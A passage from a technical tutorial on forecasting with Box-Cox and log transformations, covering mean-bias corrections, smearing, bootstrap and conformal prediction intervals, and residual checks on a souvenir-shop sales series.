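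When λ is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, the inverse is a polynomial, and its mean depends on only a few moments of the normal distribution. For λ = 1/2, y = (1 + w/2)². Writing w as μ + σz, where z is standard normal, turns this into (√m + σz/2)². Since z averages 0 and z² averages 1, the mean is m + σ²/4. Proietti and Riani (2009), in *Transformations and Seasonal Adjustment*, list the results for the most common values:

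| λ | Mean-corrected forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | m × e^(σ²/2) |
| 1/4 | m + (3/8)σ²m^(1/2) + (3/256)σ⁴ |
| 1/3 | m + (1/3)σ²m^(1/3) |
| 1/2 | m + (1/4)σ² |

In these formulas, σ² must be on the Box-Cox scale. SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* gives the square-root correction as σ² instead of σ²/4 because SAS transforms to √y. The Box-Cox version is 2(√y − 1), which has four times the variance. Using the variance from one scale in the formula for the other would make the correction either four times too large or a quarter of the correct size.

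The square-root formula is also safer than the others when errors are not normal, because it uses only their mean and variance. The formula for λ = 1/3 also requires the errors to have zero skewness, and the other two depend more heavily on the errors being normal.

The lognormal factor e^(σ²/2) also applies to the shifted logarithm and the inverse hyperbolic sine, but it multiplies a shifted value of the back-transformed forecast m. For w = ln(y + c), the factor multiplies m + c, so the mean is (m + c)e^(σ²/2) − c. With c = 1, m = 4 and σ = 1, the mean is 7.2, whereas multiplying m by the factor would give 6.6. For w = arsinh((y − ξ)/s), the factor multiplies m − ξ, so the mean is ξ + (m − ξ)e^(σ²/2). This correction moves the forecast away from ξ, so it lowers forecasts that are below ξ.

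For other values of λ, the back-transformed mean generally has no closed form, so SAS integrates numerically over the normal distribution, which takes very little computing time.

### Approximate formulas

A Taylor expansion gives a correction for any smooth transformation. Near μ, h(w) is approximately h(μ) + h′(μ)(w − μ) + ½h″(μ)(w − μ)². Averaging gives a mean of about h(μ) + ½σ²h″(μ), which for Box-Cox is

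m × [1 + (1 − λ)σ²/(2m^(2λ))].

This correction assumes that σ is small enough to ignore the later terms of the expansion, but it doesn't require a particular error distribution. The R forecasting package fable uses it. Proietti and Riani describe it as exact only at λ = 1/2, but it is also identical to their own formula for λ = 1/3. At λ = 0, it replaces e^(σ²/2) with 1 + σ²/2, which gives 112.5 instead of 113.3 in the sales example, but 150 instead of 165 if σ is 1.

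Guerrero, whose method for choosing λ appeared in Section 3, proposed another factor in 1993:

{½ + ½[1 + 2λ(1 − λ)σ²/m^(2λ)]^(1/2)}^(1/λ).

This correction approaches the exact lognormal factor as λ approaches 0, where the Taylor formula is least accurate. Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2001), in *Bootstrap Prediction Intervals for Power-transformed Time Series*, preferred it to the earlier corrections because it is simple and general.

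The table compares the formulas for an uncorrected forecast of 100. For each λ, σ is set so that one standard deviation on the transformed scale corresponds to about 50 units near 100:

| λ | Exact mean under normality | Taylor | Guerrero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 113.31 | 112.50 | 113.31 |
| 1/4 | 109.45 | 109.38 | 109.48 |
| 1/3 | 108.33 | 108.33 | 108.34 |
| 1/2 | 106.25 | 106.25 | 106.16 |

Changing the correction formula changes the forecast by less than one unit, while leaving out the correction lowers it by 6 to 13 units. The correction shrinks as λ rises. If c is the size of a typical error relative to the level (0.5 here), the Taylor factor is 1 + (1 − λ)c²/2, so a square root needs about half the correction of a logarithm.

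The correction hardly matters when the uncertainty is small. Proietti and Riani used λ = 1/4 to estimate the seasonally adjusted values of the engineering firm's sales series from Section 3, and the uncorrected estimates were on average only 0.19% too low. However, these were estimates of past values, and forecasts are much less certain.

Software packages differ in whether they report the mean or the median forecast. R's fable package returns means automatically, but the older forecast package returns medians unless the user sets biasadj to TRUE, according to Hyndman and O'Hara-Wild. The same log-scale forecast could therefore appear as 112.5 in fable and 100 in forecast. SAS's exponential smoothing procedure reports means by default and medians as an option, according to *The ESM Procedure*.

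### Using the residuals instead of a normal distribution

Nelson and Granger warned that the normal-theory corrections might be quite inappropriate when the transformed data are not normal, as was the case for most of their 21 series. Duan (1983) proposed an alternative, the smearing estimate, which uses the model's own residuals in place of a normal distribution. It adds each of the n residuals eᵢ to the transformed forecast, back-transforms the sums and averages them:

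(1/n) Σ h(μ + eᵢ).

For the logarithm, the smearing estimate is the uncorrected forecast multiplied by the average of the exponentiated residuals. If a model has five residuals, −0.6, −0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, their exponentials average 1.128. The lognormal factor for the same residuals, whose variance is 0.228, is 1.121. The smearing factor is slightly higher because the residuals are skewed to the right. For most other transformations, the correction factor varies with the level of the forecast, so the average has to be recomputed at each level.

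Duan called the method a "low-premium insurance policy" against wrong assumptions about the distribution. Duan, Manning and Morris (1983) studied demand for medical care and found that a model with this kind of correction had a lower squared forecast error than simpler alternatives.

Smearing still assumes that the errors have the same distribution in every period. Ai and Norton (2000) stress that ignoring unequal variance can substantially bias the estimated mean. Suppose the log-scale errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.3 from January to November but 0.8 in December. The correct factors are 1.046 and 1.377, but pooling all the residuals gives a single factor of about 1.074. Forecasts would then be almost 3% too high for most of the year and 22% too low in December, which may be the most important month for sales. Using a separate factor for December would fix this, but that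 factor would be estimated from only one residual per year.

Outliers can also distort the factor. If one of 100 residuals is 3 on the log scale, it adds e³/100, or 0.20, to the factor, which is more than the whole correction in the sales example.

### Simulating future paths

The ordinary smearing estimate uses one-step residuals, which understate the uncertainty of forecasts further ahead. Simulation avoids this by building up the errors one period at a time. The procedure that Pascual and colleagues proposed for ARIMA models works as follows:

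1. Fit the model to the transformed series and subtract the mean from its residuals.
2. Generate an artificial history by feeding randomly drawn residuals through the fitted model, then re-estimate the coefficients from that history.
3. Starting from the last real observations, simulate a future path using the new coefficients and freshly drawn residuals.
4. Back-transform every value on the path.
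5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and average the simulated values at each horizon.

The average is the mean-corrected forecast, and the median of the same values estimates the median. The method assumes that λ and the form of the model are correct, and that the errors are independent and all have the same distribution, which need not be normal. Step 2 allows for uncertainty in the coefficients, which the formulas above leave out.

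Simulation is especially useful for totals. Summing each path over twelve months gives a set of simulated annual totals. Their mean estimates the expected annual total, and their median estimates the median annual total, which can't be calculated from the separate monthly forecasts. These estimates contain some random noise. In the sales example, the standard deviation on the original scale is about 60, so the average of 1,000 paths has a standard error of about 1.9. With 10,000 paths, it falls to 0.6.

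### Why the correction grows with the horizon

The σ² in every formula is the variance of the forecast at the horizon in question. An ARIMA forecast h periods ahead misses all the shocks that arrive in those h periods. If ψⱼ is the effect of a shock j periods after it arrives, with ψ₀ = 1, the variance is

σₕ² = σ₁²(ψ₀² + ψ₁² + … + ψₕ₋₁²).

Every new term is zero or positive, so the variance never falls as the horizon lengthens. How fast it grows depends on how long shocks last. The table shows the lognormal factor for two models of the logarithm of monthly sales, both with a one-step standard deviation of 0.1:

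| Months ahead | 1 | 12 | 36 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk: shocks are permanent | 1.005 | 1.062 | 1.197 | 1.350 |
| Autoregression: shocks fade by 10% a month | 1.005 | 1.025 | 1.027 | 1.027 |

A forecaster who applied the one-step variance at every horizon would raise the random-walk forecast for month 60 by 0.5% instead of 35%.

If the random walk has no drift, the median forecast stays flat while the mean forecast climbs, because a few paths rise very high. By month 60, about 65% of outcomes fall below the mean. A manager might mistake the corrected forecast for a prediction of growth, so it helps to show the median next to it.

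The table also shows that the long-range correction depends heavily on the model. At five years, the correction is 35% if shocks are permanent but 3% if they fade by 10% a month, and a few years of monthly data are often not enough to tell which model is right.

Errors in estimating the variance also affect the corrected forecast. If the estimate of σ² is off by d, the lognormal correction factor is off by a factor of e^(d/2). For normal errors, an estimate from n residuals has a standard error of about σ²√(2/n), which is 18% of σ² when n is 60. In the sales example, one standard error either way moves the mean-corrected forecast from 113.3 to 110.8 or 115.9. If σ were 1 instead of 0.5, the forecast would be 165, and the same relative error would move it to about 151 or 181. Fat-tailed errors make the variance estimate less precise.

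Flexible models tend to make the bias correction too small, because they can fit the training data so closely that their residuals are smaller than their future errors. Basing the correction on errors from forecasts of held-out data avoids this.

### When the mean is infinite

If a model of logarithms uses a Student's t distribution, a common remedy for residuals with fat tails (Section 1), the mean on the original scale is infinite. The density of a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom falls in proportion to w^−(ν+1) for large w. The mean of e^w is the integral of e^w times this density, and e^w eventually grows faster than any power of w shrinks. The integral therefore diverges for every finite ν, even for ν = 30, when the distribution looks almost normal.

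The correction formulas can give finite values even when the true mean is infinite, as it is when errors on the log scale follow a t distribution. The lognormal and Taylor factors use the variance of these errors, which is finite when ν is above 2. The smearing factor is always finite because it averages a finite number of residuals, but it grows without limit as the sample grows. The median is unaffected. If the user needs a mean, the forecaster has to impose an upper limit on y, such as production capacity or the size of the market.

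As Section 2 noted, Box-Cox has the same problem when λ is between −1 and 0, including −1 itself. When w follows a truncated normal distribution, the density f(y) is proportional to y^(λ−1) × exp(−(w − μ)²/(2σ²)). The mean is infinite for the following reasons:

1. As y grows, w = (y^λ − 1)/λ approaches its ceiling of −1/λ.
2. The exponential term therefore approaches a positive constant instead of zero, so f(y) becomes proportional to y^(λ−1).
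3. The mean is the integral of y × f(y), which becomes proportional to y^λ.
4. The integral of y^λ up to a large value Y grows like Y^(λ+1)/(λ + 1) when λ is above −1, and like ln Y when λ is −1. Both increase without limit.

Truncation does not help, because it removes only values of w above the ceiling, while the problem comes from values just below it, which correspond to very large values of y. The mean is finite when λ is below −1, but the variance is infinite unless λ is below −2.

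The infinite mean matters in practice only when the ceiling is close to the centre of the forecast. If a typical error is a fraction c of the level, as before, the ceiling lies 1/(|λ|c) standard deviations above the centre. With c = 0.5 and λ = −0.1, that is 20 standard deviations, and the infinite mean has no practical effect. With λ = −0.9, the ceiling is only 2.2 standard deviations away, and an untruncated normal forecast puts 1.3% of its probability above it, where no value of y exists. For an uncorrected forecast of 100, the Taylor formula then gives a mean of 124 and Guerrero's gives 151. Such a large disagreement is a useful warning that the ceiling is close enough to matter.

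R's automatic search for λ goes as low as −0.9, so it can return a value for which the mean does not exist. Keeping λ at zero or above avoids this problem when mean forecasts are needed.

### Bias in machine-learning forecasts

Machine-learning models have the same bias when they are trained on transformed data. *Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (More, 2022) investigated persistent under-forecasting in Amazon's models of demand for its own devices, such as the Echo and the Kindle. The models were trained on two to three years of history to predict the logarithm of each item's daily sales from price, holidays, stock status and other features. Linear regression, random forests, neural networks, ARIMA with added inputs and XGBoost (which combines many small models in sequence) all forecast too low at 6, 12 and 24 weeks, across regions and device types.

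To isolate the cause, More examined how two of the models fitted their own training data. On the log scale, the residuals averaged close to zero. When More exponentiated the same predictions, actual sales were well above them on average.

For one device type in one region, the smearing factor was 1.27 for XGBoost built from linear models and 1.07 for XGBoost built from decision trees. The lognormal factors were almost the same, at 1.29 and 1.07, so the shape of the residuals was not the main difficulty. Yet smearing removed only about half of the bias, because high predictions needed a much larger correction than low ones. More therefore grouped the predictions by size and divided average actual sales by the average uncorrected prediction in each group:

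| Prediction on the log scale | Factor, linear XGBoost | Factor, tree XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1.50 | 1.02 |
| 2 to 4 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| 4 to 6 | 1.49 | 1.10 |
| 6 to 8 | 2.11 | 1.35 |
| 8 or more | 2.53 | 1.69 |

These factors probably correct for more than the bias from back-transformation. If the errors are lognormal, a factor of 2.53 implies a log-scale standard deviation of 1.36, almost twice the 0.71 implied by the overall factor of 1.29. Either the errors are far more spread out for the best-selling items, or the linear model also predicts those items too low on the log scale. Grouping corrects the forecasts in either case, as long as the pattern persists.

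The correction removes the bias in the training data by construction, so it has to be tested on later data. For a device type in another region, the 12-week percentage error fell from 39% to 25%, a reduction of 36%. (More reports it as 56%, which is the fall divided by the new error.) The error fell even though raising a median towards the mean normally increases absolute error, because More's measure adds up each item's daily forecasts over the whole horizon before comparing them with actual sales. Daily medians add up to too low a total, just as the monthly ones did earlier. Grouping did not always work best, possibly because some groups contained too little data.

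More's other method gives days with high sales more weight during training to push the log-scale predictions up. Amazon's main production setting weighted each squared error by the square root of sales. Theory supports that choice if the log-scale errors are normal, because weighting by y^a then moves the best log-scale prediction from μ to μ + aσ². With a = 1/2, this is μ + σ²/2, whose exponential is the lognormal mean. Real errors fit the normal distribution less closely, and in one comparison the best weight was the logarithm of sales for the linear version and sales itself for the tree version. More's main objection to weighting is that finding the right weight takes trial and error.

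A third option is to leave sales untransformed and change the loss function that the model minimises. More's study tested loss functions based on the Tweedie family of distributions, which includes the normal, Poisson and gamma as special cases. These loss functions suit skewed, non-negative data, and their expected value is lowest when the forecast is the mean, so no correction is necessary. They performed about as well as the production setting in many regions and better in a few. Ordinary squared error on untransformed sales consistently performed badly.

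Yu and colleagues, who work at the online retailer Alibaba, built the correction into the model. Their neural network has a second output that learns the ratio of the actual value to the back-transformed prediction, and the final prediction is the product of the two. The ratio can vary with the inputs, so it can handle unequal variance. They compared it with the standard corrections on a public dataset, CIKM16, using a model of ln(1 + y):

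| Correction | Gap between predicted and actual totals, as a share of the predicted total |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5% |
| Factor based on normal errors | 12.6% |
| Smearing | 1.8% |
| Learned ratio | 1.2% |

The normal-theory factor left a large bias because the transformed values were not normal. Smearing removed almost as much of the bias as the learned ratio, and it needs no change to the model. These were predictions for separate cases, not time series forecasts, so they do not show how well a correction works at longer horizons.

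## What happens to prediction intervals?

A prediction interval is simpler to back-transform than a mean because it needs no correction. The forecaster computes the interval on the transformed scale and applies the inverse function to both endpoints.

### Why the coverage carries over

Let h be the inverse of the transformation, and suppose the interval from L to U contains the future transformed value w with probability 95%. Because h is increasing, w lies between L and U exactly when y = h(w) lies between h(L) and h(U), so the interval from h(L) to h(U) contains y with probability 95%. Each tail also keeps its probability, because an increasing function preserves quantiles (Section 1).

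Back-transforming the endpoints of a prediction interval preserves its coverage for any increasing transformation. Rob Hyndman's post *Forecasting within limits* uses w = ln((y − a)/(b − y)) for a series of egg prices, with a = 50 and b = 400. The back-transformed intervals cannot leave the range from 50 to 400.

The proof assumes that the forecast distribution on the transformed scale is correct. If a nominal 95% interval for ln y contains only 85% of future values, the back-transformed interval also contains 85%.

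The back-transformed interval is usually asymmetric. When h is convex, as it is for Box-Cox with λ below 1, equal steps up and down on the transformed scale become a longer step up and a shorter step down. In the sales example, where the median is 100 and the log-scale standard deviation is 0.5, the 95% interval runs from 37.5 to 266, extending 62 units below the median and 166 above.

This interval has equal tails. The shortest interval with 95% coverage runs from about 26 to 232 and is 10% narrower, but sales would exceed its upper limit 4.6% of the time and fall below its lower limit only 0.4% of the time. A planner who stocks up to that upper limit would run out almost twice as often as with the equal-tailed interval.

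The endpoints should not receive the mean correction from the previous section. That correction turns a median into a mean, but the endpoints are quantiles, which the inverse function already converts correctly. Multiplying both endpoints by the lognormal factor of 1.133 would give an interval from 42.5 to 302. This interval is wider than the original but covers slightly fewer outcomes (94.3%), with 4.4% below it and 1.4% above. If the planner needs a mean, the report can give the corrected forecast of 113 with the uncorrected interval.

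Adding up back-transformed monthly endpoints does not give a valid 95% interval for the annual total. For twelve independent months like this one, the lower limits sum to 450 and the upper limits to about 3,200. The 95% interval for the total is much narrower, at roughly 1,000 to 1,800, because high and low months partly cancel out. It can be calculated directly from the totals of simulated paths.

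### How λ changes the tails

Hyndman and Athanasopoulos warn in *Transformations and adjustments* that a transformation sometimes hardly changes the forecasts but has a large effect on the prediction intervals. A formula for the endpoints shows why. Let m be the median forecast, and let c be the size of a typical error near m, as a fraction of m. On the Box-Cox scale, the standard deviation is then about c × m^λ. The endpoint that lies z standard deviations from the centre back-transforms to

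m × (1 + λzc)^(1/λ), or m × e^(zc) when λ = 0.

For small zc, both expressions are close to m × (1 + zc), whatever the λ. The differences appear further out. The table uses m = 100 and c = 0.5, so every row has the same median and the same local spread of 50 units:

| λ | 80% interval | 95% interval | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 60 to 260 | 50 to 1,074 | 43 to infinity |
| −0.5 | 57 to 217 | 45 to 384 | 37 to 789 |
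| 0 | 53 to 190 | 37.5 to 266 | 28 to 363 |
| 0.5 | 46 to 174 | 26 to 222 | 13 to 270 |
| 1 | 36 to 164 | 2 to 198 | −29 to 229 |

The upper limit for λ = −0.5 is 1.3 times the limit for λ = 1 at the 80% level, but 3.4 times at the 99% level. Real data may not be enough to choose between these values of λ. For the blowfly series in Section 3, the 95% interval for λ ran from −0.60 to 1.29, which includes the λ in every row except the first.

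A wrong λ may barely change the overall coverage but make the misses fall mostly on one side of the interval. If the logarithm is right but the forecaster uses a square root, the resulting interval, from 26 to 222, still contains 94.1% of outcomes, but 5.5% lie above it and only 0.4% below. If the forecaster uses λ = 1, coverage falls to 91.4%, and nearly all the misses are above the upper limit.

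When λ is negative, the upper limit becomes infinite once |λ|zc reaches 1, because the endpoint on the transformed scale has then reached the ceiling described in Section 2. This can happen suddenly as the horizon lengthens. For example, if λ = −0.5 and the transformed series is a random walk, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the horizon, and the 95% upper limit is 384 one step ahead, about 250,000 four steps ahead and infinite five steps ahead. A rising level has a similar effect, because c grows with the level when λ is negative.

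For positive λ, the problem is at the lower end, and the formula can hide it. With λ = 0.5 and a local spread of 150 instead of 50, the expression in brackets is −0.47 at the lower endpoint. The formula squares this and gives a lower limit of 22, although the correct limit is zero. *Learning non-Gaussian Time Series using the Box-Cox Gaussian Process* (Rios and Tobar, 2018) uses a version of the inverse that keeps the sign of the bracket. It would give −22, from which the forecaster can at least see that the limit should be set to zero.

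### Simulations with non-normal errors

Most software assumes normal errors on the transformed scale. Pascual and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating series whose logarithms followed one of three ARIMA models. The errors were normal, fat-tailed (Student's t with five degrees of freedom) or skewed (a reversed exponential distribution with a long left tail). For each setting, they generated 1,000 series of 50 or 100 observations, and compared five types of interval with 1,000 simulated future values per series:

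- **Symmetric:** the mean on the original scale, plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation.
- **Back-transformed:** the normal interval for the logarithm, with both endpoints exponentiated.
- **Mean-corrected endpoints:** the back-transformed interval, with both endpoints multiplied by Guerrero's correction factor.
- **Fixed-coefficient bootstrap:** quantiles of future values simulated from the model's residuals.
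- **Full bootstrap:** the same, but with new coefficients for every simulated future.

The full bootstrap is the simulation procedure from the previous section. A 95% interval runs from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile of the back-transformed values. Pascual and colleagues used 999 of these values. The fixed-coefficient version skips generating an artificial history and re-estimating the coefficients.

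The table gives their results for nominal 95% intervals one step ahead, with 100 observations. The results for normal errors come from a first-order autoregression, and those for skewed errors come from an ARMA(1,1) model, which predicts each value from the previous value and the previous error.

| Interval | Normal errors: coverage | Missed below / above | Length | Skewed errors: coverage | Missed below / above | Length |
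|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 95% | 2.5% / 2.5% | 2.04 | 95% | 2.5% / 2.5% | 1.99 |
| Symmetric | 95.2% | 0.2% / 4.5% | 2.09 | 99.99% | 0.01% / 0% | 4.41 |
| Back-transformed | 94.6% | 2.7% / 2.7% | 2.06 | 94.4% | 5.6% / 0% | 4.05 |
| Mean-corrected endpoints | 94.3% | 3.8% / 1.9% | 2.18 | 92.3% | 7.8% / 0% | 5.29 |
| Fixed-coefficient bootstrap | 93.8% | 3.1% / 3.1% | 2.05 | 93.2% | 3.1% / 3.7% | 2.07 |
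| Full bootstrap | 94.1% | 2.9% / 3.0% | 2.04 | 94.9% | 3.0% / 2.1% | 2.15 |

With normal errors, back-transformed endpoints performed well, slightly better than either bootstrap. The symmetric interval came closest to 95% coverage, but almost all the values it missed fell on one side, because it doesn't account for skewness on the original scale. Applying the mean correction to the endpoints made the interval longer and less balanced, as the calculation for the sales example suggests.

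With skewed errors, the back-transformed interval still covered 94.4% of values, but it was about twice as long as necessary. Its coverage was good largely by coincidence, because two mistakes roughly cancelled. A reversed exponential error can never exceed one standard deviation on the upper side, yet the normal interval extends 1.96 standard deviations in that direction. After exponentiation, the upper limit is 4 times the uncorrected forecast instead of 2 times. The lower side is too short and misses twice as many values as it should.

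More data would not help, because the assumed shape is wrong. The full bootstrap uses the shape of the residuals, and its intervals came close to the ideal length. Re-estimating the coefficients mattered most in short series. With 50 observations and skewed errors, the full bootstrap had 94.3% coverage, compared with 90.9% for the fixed-coefficient version.

Fat tails caused a milder problem. In the first-order autoregression with 100 observations, nominal 80% back-transformed intervals covered 83.1% of values one step ahead, while the full bootstrap covered 79.5%. Fat tails inflate the estimated standard deviation, which makes an 80% interval based on the normal distribution too wide. Three steps ahead, the back-transformed intervals covered 80.2%, probably because a sum of several errors is closer to normal than a single error.

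Pascual and colleagues also tried three real series, which provide weaker evidence. For the engineering firm's sales from Section 3, they used λ = 1/3, fitted the model to 65 months and forecast the next 12. The bootstrap and back-transformed intervals had the same coverage. The bootstrap intervals were usually slightly shorter, but one month ahead the 95% bootstrap interval was 175 units long, against 166 for the back-transformed one. For the real exchange rate between the dollar and the pound, the bootstrap's 80% intervals contained one more of the 24 test observations than the back-transformed intervals did, a difference that could easily be chance.

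### Allowing for uncertainty in λ

All five methods treated λ as known. Pascual and colleagues suggested estimating it within the bootstrap but left this for further research, because it was not obvious which inverse transformation to use when each simulated history produces its own λ.

The difficulty is that coefficients belong to the scale on which they were estimated. A sales level of 100 is 4.6 on the transformed scale when λ is 0 but 18 when λ is 0.5, so a model's constant from one scale is meaningless on the other. A joint bootstrap can avoid this by keeping each λ together with its own coefficients:

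1. Estimate λ and the model from the real series, and simulate an artificial history on the transformed scale.
2. Back-transform that history, and re-estimate both λ and the coefficients from it.
3. Transform the real series with the new λ, and compute its residuals under the new coefficients.
4. Simulate a future from the last real observations, using those residuals, and back-transform it with the new λ.
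5. Repeat many times and take the quantiles at each horizon.

Bayesian estimation also accounts for uncertainty in λ. It combines a prior distribution for λ, the coefficients and the error variance with the likelihood, which includes the Jacobian term. The resulting joint posterior distribution describes which combinations of these values are plausible given the data. Each simulated future uses one combination drawn from the posterior and is back-transformed with that combination's λ. *Monte Carlo inference for semiparametric Bayesian regression* (2023) criticises the common shortcut of fixing the transformation at a single estimate, which leaves out its uncertainty. *Consistent Estimation in Box-Cox Transformed Linear Mixed Models* (2015) cites 2005 work by Lee and colleagues on Bayesian inference for λ when the data have time-series dependence.

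The prior for λ matters when the data provide little information about it. If the prior allows strongly negative values, some simulated futures can reach the ceiling, and the upper limit of a 95% interval becomes infinite once more than 2.5% of them do. A prior that is too narrow understates the uncertainty, which may partly explain the tiny standard error in the Bayesian analysis of the blowfly data (Section 3).

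Estimating λ adds little error near the centre of the forecast distribution. Carroll and Ruppert (1981) examined this in *On prediction and the power transformation family*, after Bickel and Doksum had shown how uncertain the regression coefficients become when λ is unknown. Errors in λ and the coefficients are strongly correlated and largely offset each other in a prediction on the original scale. For a straight-line regression with normal errors, a true λ of 0 and a large sample, estimating λ increased the mean squared error of the predicted median by at most 50% on average. In a more general approximation for small, symmetric errors, the increase was 1/p, where p is the number of coefficients.

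The 50% increase has little effect on the variance of a forecast because it applies only to the error in estimating the median. With two coefficients and 100 observations, that error adds about 2% to the variance when λ is known and about 3% when it has to be estimated. The rest of the variance comes from the random error in the future value.

The tails are more sensitive. Suppose that the data leave λ = 0, 0.5 and 1 equally plausible, with the same median of 100 and local spread of 50 as before. Averaging the three forecast distributions gives these intervals:

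| | λ fixed at 0.5 | Average over the three values |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | 26 to 222 | 21 to 228 |
| 99% interval | 13 to 270 | 0 to 302 |

(The average includes some impossible negative values from λ = 1, so the lower limit of its 99% interval is set to zero.)

The 95% interval hardly changes, but the upper limit of the 99% interval rises by 12%. Collins (1991), in *Prediction Techniques for Box-Cox Regression Models*, also found in simulations that uncertainty about λ "may be relatively unimportant". In the same study, intervals that treated the estimates as exact were biased for some parameter values, and the usual form of stochastic simulation gave badly biased predictions until Collins modified it. A forecaster with a short data history will therefore often gain more by checking the shape of the errors than by modelling the uncertainty in λ, unless the decision depends on an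 extreme quantile.

### Conformal prediction on a transformed scale

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from past forecast errors, without assuming that they are normal. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Fit the model to one part of the data.
2. Forecast a separate calibration set and record the n absolute errors.
3. For a 95% interval, find the error whose rank from the smallest is 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
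4. The interval for a new value is the forecast plus or minus q.

If the new error is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 errors, it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than q. A 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration errors, and a 99% interval needs at least 99, which is a lot for monthly data.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information. Time series violate this. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) notes that the plain method's intervals still often have close to their intended coverage in practice, and develops a theory to explain why.

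A forecaster can run all four steps on the transformed scale and back-transform the endpoints. The coverage guarantee carries over by the same argument as before. The benefit is that the width of the interval can vary with the level of the forecast. Suppose that half of a shop's months have a median forecast of 100 and half have one of 400, and that errors are normal on the log scale with a standard deviation of 0.2. With a large calibration set, the nominal 90% intervals are approximately as follows:

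| | Forecast of 100 | Coverage | Forecast of 400 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated on the original scale | −2 to 202 | Almost 100% | 298 to 502 | 80% |
| Calibrated on the log scale | 72 to 139 | 90% | 288 to 556 | 90% |

Both methods cover 90% of all months. On the original scale, however, the same q of about 102 applies to both levels, so the intervals are far too wide in quiet months and too narrow in busy ones. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) suggests that stabilising the variance before applying the ordinary method may help.

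The data need transforming, not the errors. Taking the logarithm of each absolute error computed on the original scale preserves the order of the errors, so step 3 selects the same error. *On training locally adaptive CP* (2023) states this result for any single increasing function of the errors.

The overall coverage guarantee holds even with a poor λ, as long as the forecaster chooses λ without using the calibration set. A poor λ still makes these intervals too wide at some levels and too narrow at others. The normal interval has no such overall guarantee when λ is wrong.

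Hoff and Basu (2026), in *Extended rank regression for all ordinal data*, compared transformation with calibration on ten years of daily rainfall in Seattle. They predicted each day's rain from the previous day's weather and the season, refitted the models every week from July 2021, and aimed for 80% coverage. A linear model on the original scale covered 88% of all days, but fewer than 40% of the wettest eighth. Taking the fourth root of rainfall brought coverage somewhat closer to 80% across rainfall levels. For the linear models, it did this better than conformal calibration, even when the calibration gave more weight to days with similar weather.

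Their own method came closest to 80% across the levels. It leaves the transformation unspecified, which avoids estimating λ, and uses only the order of the observations. The model predicts where the next value will rank among the past ones, and the past values at the corresponding ranks become the interval's endpoints. They produced both a Bayesian and a conformal version. The method is poorly suited to a growing series, since no past value can serve as the upper limit once the forecast passes the old maximum.

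The rainfall comparison has a weakness because Hoff and Basu grouped the days by how much rain fell, not by how much the model forecast. Even perfect intervals would cover too few of the wettest days, because those days are the most likely to exceed an upper limit. If the weather variables had no predictive value, a correct equal-tailed 80% interval would cover only 20% of the wettest eighth of days. Grouping by forecast would show more clearly whether the intervals were the right width.

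Calibrating on a transformed scale can also make intervals worse. If the errors do not grow with the level, the logarithm makes the intervals for high forecasts too wide. Zeros can cause more serious trouble. Suppose a forecaster uses ln(y + 0.001), and that on more than 5% of calibration days the forecast is 5 items but nothing sells. Each of those errors is 8.5 on the transformed scale, so q is at least 8.5. Because the interval is symmetric on that scale, the 95% upper limit for a forecast of 5 is then at least 25,000 items. Using signed errors, with a separate quantile for each side, would keep the days without sales from raising the upper limit.

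Another solution is to calibrate the whole forecast distribution. Wu, Leisen and Rubio (2025), in *Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes*, study proportions, for which ordinary conformal intervals can extend below 0 or above 1. They recommend the score |Φ⁻¹(F(y))|, where F(y) is the model's probability of a value up to y. An outcome at the model's 97.5% quantile scores 1.96, whatever the shape of the distribution. A cutoff of q on this score gives an interval between the model's quantiles at probabilities Φ(−q) and Φ(q), so the interval stays within the possible range and has the right asymmetry if F does. An increasing transformation leaves the score unchanged if F describes the same forecast distribution on both scales. The choice of λ then matters only through its effect on the quality of that distribution.

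A transformation corrects only for changes in spread that follow the level of the series. Errors may also grow during a financial crisis or a heatwave while the level stays the same, and a fixed quantile q then gives intervals that are too narrow on both the original and the transformed scale. *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2026) addresses this by combining a conformal correction with local evidence from past errors, instead of relying on one quantile for the whole calibration period.

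## How can a forecaster check whether a transformation helped?

A transformation has helped if it improves the forecasts in their original units, compared with the same model fitted to the untransformed data. Checks on the transformed scale can reveal faults, but they can't show whether the forecasts improved in the original units.

The monthly sales of a souvenir shop at a beach resort in Queensland make a good test case. *Using R for Time Series Analysis*, from A Little Book of R for Time Series, lists all 84 values, from January 1987 to December 1993. Annual sales rose from about $65,000 to $363,000, and the sharp peak each December grew with them.

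The model here is simple enough for a spreadsheet. It forecasts each month's sales as those of the same month in the previous year plus the average year-on-year change so far. On the log scale, adding the average change means multiplying the previous year's sales by a growth factor.

### Residual checks

The first year has no residuals, because it has no earlier year to compare with. That leaves 72:

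| | Original scale | Log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, 1988–1990 | 2,137 | 0.239 |
| Standard deviation, 1991–1993 | 7,029 | 0.196 |
| Skewness | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| Largest residual, in standard deviations | 5.5 | 2.9 |

A forecaster can check whether the spread of the residuals still depends on the level of the series. Average monthly sales were 2.3 times as high in the second half as in the first. From the first half to the second, the residuals' standard deviation more than tripled on the original scale but fell slightly on the log scale, so the logarithm removed most of the link between spread and level. A plot of residuals against fitted values shows this in more detail. Comparing spread with level cannot show whether the errors are normal.

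A **quantile plot** shows the sorted residuals against the values expected from a normal distribution. Normal residuals lie close to a straight line, right-skewed residuals curve upwards, and fat tails make the points bend away from the line at both ends. The largest of 72 normal residuals should be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The log-scale maximum of 2.9 is unremarkable, but the original-scale maximum of 5.5 (December 1992) is far off the line. The plot gives little information about extreme quantiles, because only a few points lie there.

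The sample skewness of 72 independent normal residuals has a standard error of about 0.29, so a value of 0.03 is consistent with symmetry and a value of 3.0 is not. Residuals with symmetric fat tails also have skewness near zero, so the quantile plot is still needed to detect them.

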